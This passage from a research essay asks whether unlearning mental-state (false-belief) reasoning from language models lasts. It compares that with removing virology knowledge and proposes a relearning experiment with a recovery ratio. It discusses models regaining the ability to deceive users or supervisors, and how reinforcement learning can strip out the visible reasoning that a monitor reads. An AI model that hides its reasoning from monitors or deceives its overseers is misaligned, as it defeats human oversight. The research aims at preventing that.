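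The rule covers only what people witness, so somebody would have to extend it to handle a neighbour telling Maxi about the drawer, or Maxi noticing crumbs beside it. It does not cover irony, embarrassment, or what a customer hopes to get from a phone call. But it is enough for the trick with the hotel guest and the clock in Slater and colleagues' task, so a model could recover enough to plan that deception while still being poor at conversation.

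### How this differs from hazardous biology

Hazardous biology is easier to keep out of a model than mental-state reasoning, partly because text about it is scarce. Much of the relevant knowledge is in specialist papers and is expensive to collect. Belief questions cost almost nothing to produce, because a program can write the story and work out the right answer.

Mental-state reasoning is probably easier for a model to reconstruct after removal than knowledge of virology. The rule that solves Maxi's story, a false-belief test, fits in a sentence, and every useful assistant has the other skills the story requires. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology can't use general reasoning to deduce the result of a laboratory experiment it has never read about, although a very capable model might work out some of the missing steps.

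Developers also have less control over mental-state content in later data than over virology. A company can search customers' fine-tuning files for virology and reject the few that contain it, but rejecting every file in which somebody wants or misunderstands something would turn away almost all its customers. An assistant that can search the web or remember earlier conversations also keeps encountering such text after training ends.

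### The best case for lasting removal

Removal has the best chance of lasting in a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The developer could let customers train the model only for tasks such as sorting invoices or completing code, test each new version for mental-state reasoning, and discard any version in which that reasoning had returned.

Such a developer might also face few determined attackers. Anyone who wants an AI that can manipulate people can use a different model, so removal would mainly guard against the developer's own system deceiving its users or supervisors. The main danger would then be that the model regains the ability by accident, which is easier to control than an attack. Sarangi and Salam's results are also somewhat encouraging, since a model that relearned to pass one test might not have regained the broader ability.

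Prompts and step-by-step reasoning could still bring back mental-state reasoning, but the developer could watch for both. If a model could track beliefs only by writing down who was in the kitchen, for example, a monitor could read the list. That would be an improvement on a model that tracks beliefs without writing them down.

This advantage would last only as long as the model needed to write the list. In Lu and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning cut the length of a 1.5-billion-weight model's answers by 88 per cent while its HI-ToM score rose from 41 to 79 per cent. The model may have learned a shortcut, but the example shows that training for results can remove visible steps without lowering the score. To keep the advantage, a developer would have to avoid such training on tasks that involve people. That might be practical for a coding assistant but would be very difficult for a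 general chatbot.

### A relearning experiment

Deeb and Roger's test doesn't suit skills, but the comparison in *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) would suit them. The paper studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between things. It applies the same fine-tuning to an unlearned model and to one retrained without the forgotten data.

An experiment on mental-state reasoning would need three models: the original, an unlearned copy, and a control of the same size that had never acquired the ability. Ideally, the control would come from the missing pretraining experiment. An easier substitute would be a saved copy of OLMo 2 from before it began to score above chance on false-belief tests. That copy would also know less about everything else, so it might learn slowly for unrelated reasons, which would make the unlearning look less thorough than it was.

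Researchers would give each model the same treatments, starting from a fresh copy each time:

| Treatment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Customer-service conversations, without false-belief stories | Whether ordinary product training restores the ability |
| False-belief questions with answers | Whether a small targeted set does |
| Code and outdated photographs | Whether any fine-tuning has an effect |
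| No training, but the kitchen rule in the prompt | Whether general skills are enough |

For the fine-tuning treatments, the number of examples could rise from 50 to 200, 800 and 3,200, with two passes through each set. At 300 tokens per example, the largest run on a 13-billion-weight model would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations, roughly a two-millionth of the estimate for pretraining it. This is little enough computation that the researchers could try several learning rates, report the strongest recovery, and repeat each run five times.

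The main measure would be *G*, the gap between stories in which a character missed the move and stories in which the character saw it, as calculated for the OLMo 2 models. After *n* examples, the share of the original model's advantage over the control that the unlearned model has recovered is

*R*(*n*) = (*G*_unlearned(*n*) − *G*_control(*n*)) / (*G*_original(*n*) − *G*_control(*n*))

Suppose after 200 examples the gap is 60 points for the original model, 50 for the unlearned one and 20 for the control. *R* is then (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75, so unlearning mostly suppressed the ability rather than removed it. If *R* is near zero, the unlearned model has no head start over one that never had the ability. The measure becomes unreliable once the control has nearly caught up with the original, so the researchers should also report how many examples each model needs to reach a gap of, say,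 40 points.

A developer could get a low *R* and still see the ability return. If the unlearned model and the control both reached a gap of 50 points after 800 examples, the removal would have been thorough, but the ability would still have come back. Better unlearning could not prevent this, because even a model that had never had the ability would learn it just as fast.

The test questions should look different from the training questions, and could include emails about the cancelled meeting and messages like the one about the orange light. Before using any questions, the researchers should ask a strong model to look for simple rules that answer them. Zhong and colleagues flag a dataset if such a rule beats guessing or always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points.
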